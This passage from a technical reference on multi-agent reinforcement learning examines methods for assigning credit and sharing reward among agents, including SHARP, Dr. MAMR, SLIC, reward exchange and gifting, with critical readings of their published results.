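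The researchers trained the team on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks not used in training. The scores below are percentages.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
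| MATPO, shared reward | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's abstract reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent methods, which is a relative gain over the average of four baselines, one of them untrained. Relative to MATPO, the strongest baseline, the gain is 5.7%, or the 1.75 points mentioned above. More than half of that gain comes from MuSiQue, where the 3.76-point improvement amounts to seven or eight questions out of 200. With so few questions, the sampling error in a single score is about 3.5 points, although testing both methods on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

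Marginal credit raised the MuSiQue score from 47.00 to 47.60 when only the planner received it, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did. The starting score of 47.00 matches the score listed for MATPO. If MATPO served as the version without marginal credit, the gain also includes the effects of the tool score and of comparing each agent with its own average.

Calculating marginal credit for every worker also roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained team then used about 9% fewer tokens per question. A shared-reward team could have spent the extra time on more attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that no study has systematically compared many attempts with crude credit against fewer attempts with precise credit, so it is unclear which makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

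### What masking leaves behind

SHARP masks a worker's contribution but keeps what the other agents did. This causes trouble when later messages depended on the hidden one.

Suppose the question is who was mayor of the town where a certain novelist was born. The first worker finds the town, and the planner then asks a second worker for the town's mayor. If SHARP masks the first worker's report, the second worker's report still contains the mayor's name, so the planner can answer correctly. The first worker therefore gets a marginal credit of 0, although the second search could not have started without the first worker's report. MuSiQue consists of chained questions like this one, so the problem may be common in SHARP's training data.

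It may also affect how the researchers interpret their results. They count a worker as useful if its credit is positive and harmful if it is negative. After training with SHARP, 12.96% of workers were useful and 4.40% were harmful, so about 83% made no measured difference. The researchers suggest much of what those workers did could be redundant. But some of them may have supplied information that survived in later messages, and others belonged to runs that would have failed either way.

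*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different procedure, which replays the run up to the removed agent's first turn and then has the remaining agents write new messages. In the example, the second worker would no longer know which town to search for, so the first worker would get credit for finding it. But the planner might send the second worker to find the town instead. The first worker would then have been replaceable, so lower credit would be fair.

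Regeneration therefore comes closer to measuring what a worker contributed, while masking measures whether the planner still needed the worker's text at the end. But language models can write something different each time, so with regeneration the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the missing worker. Regeneration also requires many more model calls.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* argues that an action's credit is undefined until someone specifies what replaces the action and how the run continues. A fair comparison starts the runs with the action and its replacement from the same state, including the state of any website or program the agents were using. A written log may not be enough to reconstruct that state. Suppose an agent searches the web in half of its runs, for reasons the log omits, and all the runs succeed. The runs with searches may have needed them to succeed, or the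 searches may have been unnecessary and would have made the other runs fail. The log is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether searching helps or hurts on average.

### Lazy agents in mathematical reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving a maths problem. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both use the same model with different prompts, and every turn receives the same credit, based on the final answer.

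The researchers measured how much a step mattered by stopping the model from attending to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's dropped almost to zero during training with ReMA. That agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the other agent had written. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 despite the training. Prompting the agents to avoid trivial replies raised it only to 75.6.

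The researchers trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore reinforces the choices made in the shorter attempt more strongly. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent took fewer turns, so the formula favoured them.

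The paper adds that short failures receive a smaller penalty than long ones, which seems to be a mistake, because the same division gives short failures a larger penalty per turn. The formula favours short successes and long failures, so it can explain laziness only where the lazy team still gets the right answer often enough.

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards restarts that make a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. It also gives each step credit for its influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps in other attempts.

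The researchers call this influence measure "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't use coalitions. It also doesn't measure whether a step helped, since a confidently wrong instruction can strongly influence the next step. The reward for the final answer has to correct for that. As printed, the formula subtracts in the wrong order and would penalise influence, but this is presumably a misprint, because both agents' influence rose during training.

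With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.43 over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 51.97 for ReMA, whose agents share credit, and 55.08 for a single agent trained with GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter version, Dr. MAMR averaged 62.49, ReMA 57.24 and the single agent 58.05, although the single agent scored slightly higher than Dr. MAMR on two of the seven benchmarks. ReMA scored lower on average than the single agent at both model sizes.

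The researchers also removed each change in turn and retested the smaller model on four of the benchmarks. Influence credit appeared to matter most, based on the averages.

| Method | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Without restarts | 47.2 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 46.2 |
| Without the turn-count correction | 45.0 |
| Without influence credit | 43.6 |
| ReMA | 41.0 |

Without influence credit, the team would again have done worse than a single agent. This is better evidence for individual credit than the SHARP results, but two of the four benchmarks are small. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the full method solved six and the version without influence credit solved four.

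Repeated training runs would help show which of these differences are reliable, but an audit in *From Reasoning to Agentic* found them in only 9 of 27 papers on training agents or teams of agents.

### Contributions from a single run

The single-run method of Jiang and colleagues, semantic cooperative games, needs neither masking nor regeneration. Its algorithm, SLIC, has four steps:

1. Find the statements in the final answer that earned points under a scoring rubric.
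2. Have a language model trace each statement back through the messages to its sources.
3. Work out which sets of agents would have been enough to produce the statement, and drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. Divide the statement's points among the agents by Shapley value.

Suppose one agent finds a piece of evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer from the original. The finder and the writer can produce the answer without the rewriter, so they each get half the points and the rewriter gets nothing. In the mayor example, SLIC should credit the first worker, since the second worker's report depends on the name of the town.

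Jiang and colleagues prove that their method gives the ordinary Shapley value if the outcome depends only on which agents are present, their order doesn't matter, and the record shows every dependency. They tested the method on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked independently so that these conditions would hold. With only three agents, they could run every possible team and calculate exact Shapley values. They measured agreement with the exact ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

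| Method | Agreement (τ) | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Asking a model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 13.7 |

Removing one agent at a time, as SHARP does, was a fairly poor guide to Shapley values here. These agents did not build on one another's messages, so the masking problem can't explain the gap, which probably comes from overlap in their work.

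The test shows that SLIC works when agents don't interact, which is when tracing messages is least necessary. When agents do interact, there is no exact answer to compare against, and the result depends on a language model's judgment of where each statement came from. Jiang and colleagues report that different models drew different graphs but produced similar shares. They did not train a team on these shares, so the experiment supports using SLIC to explain a run but doesn't show whether it would improve learning.

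### Finding the agent that caused a failure

A list of each agent's contributions may not show someone debugging a team which agent went wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this with teams built for four tasks: summarising meetings, working with tables of figures, applying legal rules and answering medical questions. They inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time, recorded how far the team's score fell, and compared each drop with that agent's contribution in the run without false statements.

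The average rank correlation was 0.868 for moderate and severe errors and 0.612 for mild errors. For the legal teams, it never exceeded 0.700. Contribution is therefore a reasonable first guess at which agent could do the most damage, but some agents that added little content could still make the whole team fail because of their position.

These correlations concern errors that the researchers planted, so they do not show how often SLIC would name the right agent after an ordinary failure. In the earlier medical test, SLIC correctly identified the agents responsible for 150 of 175 scored items, or 86%. But its larger errors included the cases that matter most for assigning blame: items that deduct points for bad content, and cases where several agents broke a rule together.

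Yang and colleagues propose treating successes and failures differently. After a success, they would divide the reward among the agents by Shapley value, then split each agent's share among its messages. After a failure, they would find the first error and penalise it, while rewarding later attempts to repair it. Rewarding repairs avoids a flaw in some methods for single models, which treat everything after the first error as wrong. In a team, a later agent may have noticed the error and tried to fix it.

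The proposal is untested. Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and leave the experiments to future work. Their expectation that an agent that duplicates a teammate's work will get almost no credit is also wrong as stated. It holds for difference rewards, but not always for Shapley values. In the earlier coder-tester example, a redundant second tester had a Shapley value of 1 out of 10, the same as the first tester.

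SHARP assigns blame through negative credits, and training with it reduced the share of harmful workers from 5.48% to 4.40%. But whether a worker counts as harmful depends on the answer key. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist at the time, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican".

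## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this reference, cooperation becomes the better choice once each player gives the other more than a quarter of its reward. Nobody has to trace who contributed what, because each player has a stake in the other's result. The required share depends on how many agents there are and whom each agent's choices affect. In games with many steps, researchers can only estimate it by training agents.

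### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this arrangement reward exchange. Before play begins, n agents agree that each will keep a fraction s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the others. Agent i then ends up with

r′_i = s × r_i + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × (sum of the others' rewards)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1, of which it keeps s. It also lowers the other player's reward by 3, of which the defector would have received 3(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore better if

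s < 3(1 − s), or s < 3/4

The calculation is the same whatever the other player does, so below 3/4 cooperation is dominant. At exactly 3/4, both players are indifferent. If each keeps 70%, the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **Defect** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Only the division of the total in each cell has changed. Willis and his co-authors call the limit of 3/4 the game's symmetrical self-interest level, "symmetrical" because everyone keeps the same fraction. A high level means a small amount of sharing is enough.

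The level falls as the group grows. Suppose that defecting gains a player d and costs the others c in total. The defector holds a stake of only (1 − s)/(n − 1) in each of their rewards, so the level is

s* = c / [c + d(n − 1)]

With c = 3 and d = 1, three players can each keep up to 60% of their reward, ten can keep 25%, and a hundred can keep about 3%. If cooperating always raises the total reward, the share each player can keep never falls below 1/n, which is equivalent to a team reward split equally among all players.

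OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used the same kind of mixing. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the designers raised a "team spirit" setting by hand during training. By the paper's formula, each agent kept 76% of its reward at first and 20%, an equal share for five, by the end.

### Dominance and graded choices

An older measure has a weaker requirement than dominance. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff and look for the smallest α that makes a best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its choice alone. For this Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest α is 1/2. Each player then gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other's a weight of 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as under reward exchange.

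The two measures give different results for the Stag Hunt, where a player's best choice is to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so Apt and Schäfer's measure requires no sharing. Willis and his co-authors require cooperation to be the better choice even against a defector, so in their version of the game each player can keep only 2/3 of its own reward.

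Some games with graded choices have an infinite selfishness level, so no α is large enough. Apt and Schäfer's examples include a tragedy of the commons and competition between firms that choose how much to produce. The best outcome for the firms as a group is what a cartel would choose, so their customers may benefit when the firms fail to reach it.

But an infinite level can make the problem look worse than it is. Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each animal yields 1 − X when the two herds together use a fraction X of the pasture's capacity. Their total earnings peak at X = 1/2. Without sharing, they graze up to X = 2/3 and earn 89% of the maximum. If each keeps 55% of its earnings and gives the other herder the rest, they graze up to about 0.52 and earn 99.8%. They stop at exactly 1/2 only if they split all earnings equally, because near the optimum one more animal barely reduces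 their combined earnings but still raises its owner's.

### Targeted transfers

Equal exchange is wasteful when it gives a stake to someone whose choices don't affect the giver. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the others 3 in total. In the first, the other two players get 1.5 each. In the second, the full 3 goes to one neighbour, so player 1 helps player 2, player 2 helps player 3, and player 3 helps player 1.

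Under equal exchange, both games have a level of 3/5. A player that keeps 3/5 of its own reward receives 1/5 of each other player's reward, so by defecting it gains 3/5 and loses 1/5 of 3, which is also 3/5.

In the second game, however, player 2 has no reason to give player 3 a stake, since only player 1's choice affects player 2. If each player pays only the one that helps it, all three can keep 3/4. A reward transfer matrix records who gives what to whom:

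| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to 1, so sharing neither creates nor destroys reward. Each column lists one player's stakes. Player 1 holds 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of player 2's, so by defecting it gains 3/4 and loses 1/4 of 3, which is also 3/4. The gain and loss are again equal.

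As printed, Willis and his co-authors' formula multiplies the matrix by the rewards row by row. Here, that would give player 1 a stake in player 3, whom its choice doesn't affect, so player 1 would defect. Their algorithm correctly uses the columns, as does the formula from Gemp and colleagues, whose agents adjust such a matrix as they learn.

The general self-interest level is the largest fraction that every player can keep when the players may use any such matrix. It is 3/4 in the second game but still 3/5 in the first, where each player affects both of the others and targeting doesn't help. In these games, each player ends up with 3 under either scheme when all three cooperate, so keeping a larger fraction doesn't increase anyone's total reward. But the players transfer less, which is useful if transfers are costly or difficult to enforce.

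In larger groups, the structure can matter more than the number of players. With the same payoffs and ten players, the levels are:

| Whom a player's choice affects | Equal exchange | Targeted transfers |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 25% | 75% |
| Everyone equally | 25% | 25% |
| A central player affects everyone, and the others affect only the central player | 25% | 25% |

Targeting doesn't help in the last case because the central player has to share its single reward with all nine others. If the players stand in a circle and their influence halves with each step, the level never falls below 3/7, or about 43%, however large the group. Each player only has to share its reward with its two nearest neighbours, and the other players receive shares from their own neighbours.

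### Finding the best matrix

For irregular games, Willis and his co-authors find the matrix with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It maximises a number z, subject to these conditions:

- Every player keeps at least a fraction z of its own reward.
- Every entry of the matrix is between 0 and 1, and every row adds up to 1.
- For each player, and for every combination of choices by the others, cooperating pays at least as well as defecting after the transfers.

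In one irregular three-player game, the program raised the fraction of reward each player could keep from 36.4% under equal exchange to 48.7%. With n players, the third condition produces n × 2^(n−1) constraints, or 12 for three players and more than a million for seventeen. Solving a test game on a laptop took 0.02 seconds with eight players and 86 seconds with seventeen, roughly tripling with each added player.

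The method also relies on a strict definition of a social dilemma, in which each additional cooperator raises the group's total. Many tasks don't fit this definition. Willis and his co-authors describe a three-player game in which the group does best if exactly two cooperate. Equal exchange can't determine which player should not cooperate, because it treats identical players identically. A targeted matrix can, if the players agree on their roles in advance, but then some of them can keep only 3/11 of their reward. Teams that need a division of labour may therefore have to coordinate their roles as well as share rewards.

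### Estimating the level in Cleanup and Harvest

A linear program needs a list of choices and their payoffs, which nobody can write down for a game of 2,000 steps. Willis and colleagues replaced the calculation with training in their 2025 paper on Markov games. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Two of them, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

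The third, Externality Mushrooms, has five players. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. An orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards alone, starting with one player and adding others one at a time. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine steps until every agent received the group's average reward. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They deliberately started with agents that had learned to act selfishly, because if sharing can make even those agents cooperate, it has probably removed the incentive to defect.

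To pick the level, they found the value of s with the highest average total, then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, to see which other values did significantly worse, with a p-value cut-off of 0.1. The level is the largest s that did not do significantly worse than the best one. The table shows the results around that level, with p-values in brackets.

| Fraction kept, s | Value of own reward relative to another agent's | Commons Harvest total | Clean Up total |
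|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 times | 295 (0.01) | 3,646 (0.00) |
| 0.29 | 2.5 times | 540 (best) | 4,173 (0.06) |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 510 (0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 1.67 times | 524 (0.27) | 4,289 (0.20) |

For cooperation to pay, the most that agents could keep of their own reward was an estimated 29% to 33% in Commons Harvest and 25% to 29% in Clean Up. They therefore had to give away about 70% or more in both games, but still kept roughly twice the 14% they would have received under a team reward.

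The result for Commons Harvest is fairly clear, since the total nearly doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29. The Clean Up result depends on the threshold. With the more common threshold of 0.05, s = 0.29 would have passed, and the estimate would have moved up to between 0.29 and 0.33.

Externality Mushrooms has no self-interest level because it is not a social dilemma. Sharing didn't raise the group's total reward, and the group did best when one of the five players behaved selfishly. Green mushrooms give their eater less at first, but they multiply, and everyone benefits when others eat them later. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by eating them. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players never learned this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. The apparent conflict of interest was a credit assignment problem, because these agents failed to learn what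 caused a distant reward.

### Why the learned level is only an estimate

The linear program checks cooperation against everything the other agents might do, but training only tests it against the behaviours they happen to learn. Even if five selfish teams switch to cooperation, other kinds of selfish agents might not. The agents also changed together, so the experiment didn't test whether one agent would cooperate while the rest kept defecting.

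The amount of sharing needed also depends on how the agents were trained beforehand. Willis and his co-authors also trained teams starting from agents that had only played alone. These teams learned to cooperate even when each agent kept slightly more of its own reward than the estimated level, although they took longer. The estimate is better understood as how much sharing it took to get teams that were already selfish to cooperate, and other teams may need less.

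The benchmark for full cooperation is also only what the best-performing teams achieved. In Commons Harvest, those teams collected less than a single agent had collected alone, so they were still far from the true optimum. A lower s makes credit assignment harder, so a better learning algorithm could change the estimated level even if the game's incentives stayed the same.

The SocialJax experiments described earlier match these results for Cleanup, where a two-to-one ratio also did best, but not for Harvest, where that ratio did much worse than a team reward. The maps and training methods differed, so the numbers from one version of a game don't apply to another.

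### Can agents actually transfer their rewards?

During training, a designer can mix agents' rewards with a line of code, but this does not necessarily transfer any reward between them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents in Clean Up to value the others' average rewards in addition to their own, with no transfers between agents. The most productive team of this kind collected 1,530 apples, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

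Actually transferring rewards between agents would compensate the cleaner. If one of the seven agents only cleaned and the other six harvested equal amounts, the average Clean Up total at s = 0.25 would give the cleaner about 577 and each harvester about 673. Such transfers might also have helped the mixed team of language models in which Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning to its own disadvantage. Guo and colleagues report that this team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the one made up of Claude Opus 5.5, so the other members had rewards to share with it.

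Agents that can't see one another's rewards also can't check what they are owed. Mohamed and colleagues argue that other agents' rewards are rarely visible outside simulations. In their experiments, each agent could instead estimate how well others were doing from what it would have earned in their place. These estimates were enough for the agents to learn to cooperate, but they can't account for another agent valuing the same apple twice as much.

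### Are the rewards comparable?

Reward exchange assumes a common currency that everyone values equally. Suppose someone multiplies player 1's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three. Player 1 may really have more at stake, or its designer may just have chosen a different unit. Either way, its defection now gains it 3 and costs the other player 3, and the level falls from 3/4 to 1/2. (Willis and his co-authors reduce one payoff very slightly so that cooperating still raises the total.)

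The new level also affects fairness. Player 1 can't keep more than half of its reward without having a reason to defect, so when both cooperate, they end up with 6 each, even though player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 3. Player 2 would have cooperated for just 1/18 of player 1's reward. Willis and his co-authors suggest giving the excess to a neutral third party, which would divide it by an agreed rule among the players that cooperated. Player 1 could then get some of it back without regaining a reason to defect.

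Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give another example of misleading reward comparisons in *Fairness over Equality*. Two prisoners play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one receives five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. That prisoner can defect against a cooperating partner and still serve longer, so a method that equalises raw rewards would treat the defector as the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore measure each agent's reward relative to its own best and worst results.

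Reward exchange handles this case better. The five years are the same whatever either prisoner does, so they don't affect the incentives, and the level is 2/3 with or without them. But the prisoners couldn't carry out the exchange, because they can't serve part of each other's sentences.

### Are the commitments binding?

Suppose two players each agree to keep 70% of their reward and give the other player the rest, and one then defects against a cooperator. The defector earns 4 and owes 1.2. If nothing forces it to pay, it keeps all 4, which is more than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, so it still has an incentive to defect. A court could enforce the payment, or a computer program could make it automatically. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, treats a contract as a zero-sum change to the payoffs and notes that some designs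 require the players to accept the contract before it takes effect.

Selfish players may refuse to sign a reward-sharing agreement even if someone can enforce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they should sign, since they expect a reward of 1 each without an agreement and 3 each with one. In Chicken, a similar game where defecting is best against a cooperator but worst against another defector, a player may expect its partner to cooperate. It then expects 4 from defecting and only 3 under the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

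## Do agents learn to share rewards on their own?

Agents mostly don't learn to share rewards if giving reduces their own. Those that can choose to give usually stop during training, because they lose the reward immediately and may never get anything back. In the experiments so far, giving lasted mainly where designers built the transfer into the algorithm, let agents give while losing almost nothing, or prevented agents from backing out alone.

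### Gifts in a one-shot game

Suppose one player in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other 2 points regardless of what the other does. The recipient now gets 5 or 2 for cooperating and 6 or 3 for defecting, so defecting is still better by 1 either way. If the player instead pays only when the recipient cooperates, any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. The recipient's cooperation is worth 3 to the payer, so both can gain. But, as with reward exchange, something has to make the promise to pay binding.

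In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) study one-shot games in which players choose their gifts and moves at the same time. They prove that if the giver loses what the others receive, giving nothing always beats giving something. Therefore, no pure-strategy equilibrium includes a gift, and the equilibria of the original game stay the same.

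Gifts might still affect which equilibrium agents reach. In the researchers' Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who hunts alone gets −6, and a player who forages always gets 1. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is better when

2p − 6(1 − p) > 1, or p > 7/8

Hunting would be less risky if the partner promised 5 points to a lone hunter. The hunter would then lose only 1 point by hunting alone, and the threshold would fall to 2/3.

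The agents in the experiments couldn't make such a promise. Each chose whether to hunt or forage and whether to give away 10 points. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everyone hunting.

| Stag Hunt version | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter gets −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Lone hunter gets −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter gets −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
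| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped in the riskier versions, although most runs still ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues say gifts helped by reducing risk, since a lone hunter who receives one ends up with 4 instead of −6. But a forager would have received the same gift and ended up with 11, so the threshold is still 7/8. In the paper's mathematical model of learning, an agent's learning step is affected by what it loses by giving but not by the gift it receives, because nothing the agent does can change that gift.

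The reward an agent loses by giving can push it toward hunting. Learners in the model reinforce an action according to how often they choose it, multiplied by how far it beats their average. If both players hunt 60% of the time, hunting earns −1.2 on average and foraging earns 1. Without gifts, hunting is below average and becomes rarer. Now suppose each player hunts without giving 40% of the time and chooses each of the other three combinations 20% of the time. Giving then lowers a player's average reward by 4, to −4.32 before counting gifts received. Hunting without giving beats that average by 3.12, and foraging without giving beats it by 5.32. But the agent chooses the first twice as often as the second, so it reinforces hunting more (0.4 × 3.12 = 1.25, compared with 0.2 × 5.32 = 1.06), and hunting becomes more common overall. The same would happen if nobody received the gifts.

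The experiments in the table used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action separately, so the drawback works differently there. Random early gifts of 10 are much larger than payoffs of 1 or 2, and an agent may overrate whichever action coincided with them. That could explain why success with gifts was around 20% in all three one-shot, two-player versions, regardless of the risk.

### Gifting in Harvest

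The giver's loss of reward also seems to have mattered more than the gifts themselves in the first study of gifting, *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020). Ten agents played Harvest, and each could fire a beam that divided a gift of 1 among everyone in range. Under one rule, the giver lost 1. Under two others, gifts came from a separate budget that the agent couldn't use for itself, so giving took nothing from the giver's reward and added to the group's total. The budget was 40 per game under one of these rules and 1 for every two apples eaten under the other.

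Without gifts, the agents learned to overharvest, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They recovered by learning to tag one another with a second beam, which removed the tagged agent for 25 steps, leaving fewer harvesters. Gifts prevented the collapse only when they reduced the giver's own reward, and the agents that gave such gifts reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

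Lupu and Precup attribute this partly to tagging. Early in training, the algorithm forces agents to act at random, so they sometimes give by accident and lose reward if anyone is in range. Tagging whoever is in front of them avoids that loss, so the agents learned to aim before the orchard needed protecting. Lupu and Precup also suggest that gifts encouraged restraint, because these agents slid into overharvesting more slowly when tested with both beams disabled. They still ended up overharvesting.

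The agents used the gifting beam less and less under all three rules. When they had a budget, they occasionally fired the beam after the budget ran out, but only to wait. They couldn't recognise one another, so they couldn't reward agents that had given to them before.

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*. They trained pairs of agents that used simulated quantum circuits instead of ordinary neural networks to play repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards largely stopped giving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they ended up defecting, as did agents that could not give gifts.

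### Learning to Incentivize Others

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to giving, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The giver sees an immediate loss and no benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent has a policy for playing the game and a separate incentive function, which sets payments to others based on what they do. Training repeats four steps:

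1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any payments from others.
2. Each recipient j updates its policy parameters to new values θ̂_j. Payments affect this update, so θ̂_j depends on η_i, the parameters of giver i's incentive function.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Giver i adjusts η_i in the direction that would have increased its own reward from the game in the second episode.

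The last step uses the chain rule, summing over recipients j:

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ (∂θ̂_j/∂η_i) × (∂J_i/∂θ̂_j)

where J_i is the giver's return from the game. The first factor is the effect of the payments on what the recipient learned, and the second is the effect of the recipient's new behaviour on the giver. This is what researchers mean by differentiating through the recipient's learning step.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the partner cooperates half the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the giver rewards cooperation with c points and defection with d points, the partner's probability of cooperating changes by 0.1 × (c − d − 1), where 1 is the partner's gain from defecting. Without these rewards, the probability falls to 0.4. Each extra point for cooperation would raise it by 0.1. Since the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to the giver, the giver would gain 0.3 points. LIO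 therefore raises c and lowers d, and the partner starts to cooperate more once c exceeds d by more than 1.

This calculation leaves out the giver's loss. LIO subtracts the rewards an agent gives, multiplied by a weight α, from the objective used to train its incentive function, but not from the one used to train its policy. The recipient still gets the full amount, so the method creates new reward during training. Yang and colleagues set α to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, where an agent could give as much as 2 per step although an apple was worth only 1. They warn that a high α can drive the rewards given to zero before agents learn their effects.

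In the paper's Escape Room game, α was 1. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if one or two others pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. Groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8, while selfish learners had negative totals. Selfish learners that were given a "give reward" action succeeded in only some runs.

In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more than selfish learners and nearly as much as a pair trained centrally on their joint reward. The harvester kept rewarding the cleaner until the end of training, although it eventually also rewarded cleaning attempts that missed.

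Agents can also use incentives to exploit a partner. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. Since α was 0, giving these rewards did not reduce its own.

### Trading shares in future rewards

Agents can trade shares in each other's rewards instead of giving reward away. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, with two agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2.

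In the simplest design, the two agents pooled their rewards at a given step only if both chose to. They learned to defect, just like agents that couldn't share. In the second design, each agent started with all of its own reward and could swap shares of it with its partner if both agreed. These agents learned to cooperate, but only after a long period of mutual defection.

The crucial difference may be that an agent that has traded away half of its reward can't get it back unless its partner also wants to trade, whereas either agent can stop pooling at any step. When the agents could trade in steps of 10%, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own reward. They could have kept up to 2/3 according to the calculation for fixed reward exchange, so they shared more than necessary.

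In Cleanup, the agents traded once before each game. Each named the fraction of its reward it wanted to keep, and the higher fraction applied to both, so either could refuse to share. Two agents learned to divide the work and collected about 11 apples between them, while selfish agents collected very few. Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether this result was stable. With three agents, one of the trading agents learned to clean, whereas LIO produced no clear division of labour.

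### Sharing based on empathy

LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy) gives more to partners who have been more helpful than expected. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, set the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j as

w_ij = [Q_i(actual) − Q_i(expected)] / [(n − 1) × (Q_i(best) − Q_i(worst))]

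Here Q_i is agent i's estimate of its own return, given everyone's actions. "Actual" refers to what j did, "expected" is an average over what i thought j might do, and "best" and "worst" refer to j's most and least helpful actions for i. If the result is negative, j gets nothing. Agent i keeps what is left, so the group's total doesn't change.

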